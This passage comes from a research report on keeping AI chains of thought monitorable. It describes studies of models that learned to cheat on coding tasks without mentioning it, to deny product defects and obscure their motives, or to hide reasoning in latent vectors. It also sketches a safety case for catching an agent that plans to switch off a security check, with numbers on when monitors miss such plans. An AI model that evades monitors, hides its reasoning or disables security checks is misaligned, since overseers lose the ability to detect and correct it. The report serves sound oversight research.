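Anwar and colleagues first tried it on models whose monitorability they had deliberately reduced:

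- **Shortened reasoning.** A 120-billion-parameter model had learned to write less. The new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA Diamond while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME it recovered 24% and kept 73%. Another language model judged monitorability by how complete and readable the reasoning was.
- **Evading a monitor.** A coding model had learned to cheat without mentioning it. The monitor's detection rate for cheating rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. The share of answers that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%.
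- **Learning about monitoring from documents.** A customer-support model had learned to deny product defects and obscure its reasons. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor's detection rate for the remaining ones rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The method also helped on a model that hadn't been degraded. On three safety benchmarks, text monitors and probes became 3 to 11 points better at predicting whether a response would be safe. In some other tests, the chains of thought roughly doubled in length, which matters for gated models because the gate is often there to save tokens.

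Fu and colleagues took a more direct approach, training models to explain how hints and other additions to a prompt affected their decisions. The training used either examples, a monitor-based reward or token-by-token feedback from a teacher with extra instructions. Scores based on the upper limit of the detection rate rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and those based on the lower limit rose in 26. They didn't test models that were trying to evade the monitor.

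Neither study trained a gated model, and the reward used by Anwar and colleagues would need adapting for one. Developers would have to calculate the output's probability from the written text alone, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by putting the information in the latent vectors. They would also have to balance this reward against any reward for brevity. Even then, the training would favour only information that helps predict the output. A remark about the model's motives might earn nothing if the output would be just as predictable without it.

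### What a safety argument would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Li and colleagues propose a reporting standard that would suit safety cases based on written reasoning. Under this standard, the developer states exactly what it claims, what material the monitor sees, and which links between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict it has tested. If a necessary link fails its test, the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. If the developer assumes a link without testing it, the conclusion is conditional on that link.

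Suppose the developer of a gated model claims that a monitor will catch an agent planning to switch off a security check. To support this claim, the developer would need to show at least the following.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent can't plan the violation using latent steps alone | It fails when it can take latent steps but can't write its reasoning, even at the loosest gate settings |
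| The gate leaves the revealing steps in text | Logs from known violations show which steps the gate skipped |
| The action depends on the text | Changing the text changes the action, while replacing the latent vectors has little effect |
| The monitor catches the violation | It performs well on new cases with the gate on, and better than a monitor that sees only actions |
| The result lasts | It holds after further training and when the model tries to evade the monitor |

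The first and third claims offer alternatives to some extent. If an agent can plan a violation without writing it down, the developer could still rely on probes or on monitoring the agent's actions, but would then have to test those tools separately. The probe results on unfamiliar questions show why a good score on the training task isn't enough.

For the last claim, the developer would also need to consider which behavior its training rewards. Earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning makes chains of thought less monitorable, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a framework for predicting when it does. A prediction could help the developer choose a safer training method, but the developer would still need to test the finished model.

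The argument would apply only to the gate settings that the developer tested, because a new threshold can change the detection rate even if the monitor and the model's weights stay the same. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of violations when the step that reveals the violation is written and 40% when it is latent. If the gate leaves that step latent in 30% of violations, the overall detection rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. If a new threshold leaves it latent in 60% of violations, the overall detection rate falls to 60%.

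A developer who couldn't support these claims could turn off latent mode for high-risk tasks. If the agent had already taken latent steps, the developer would first reset the stored states.
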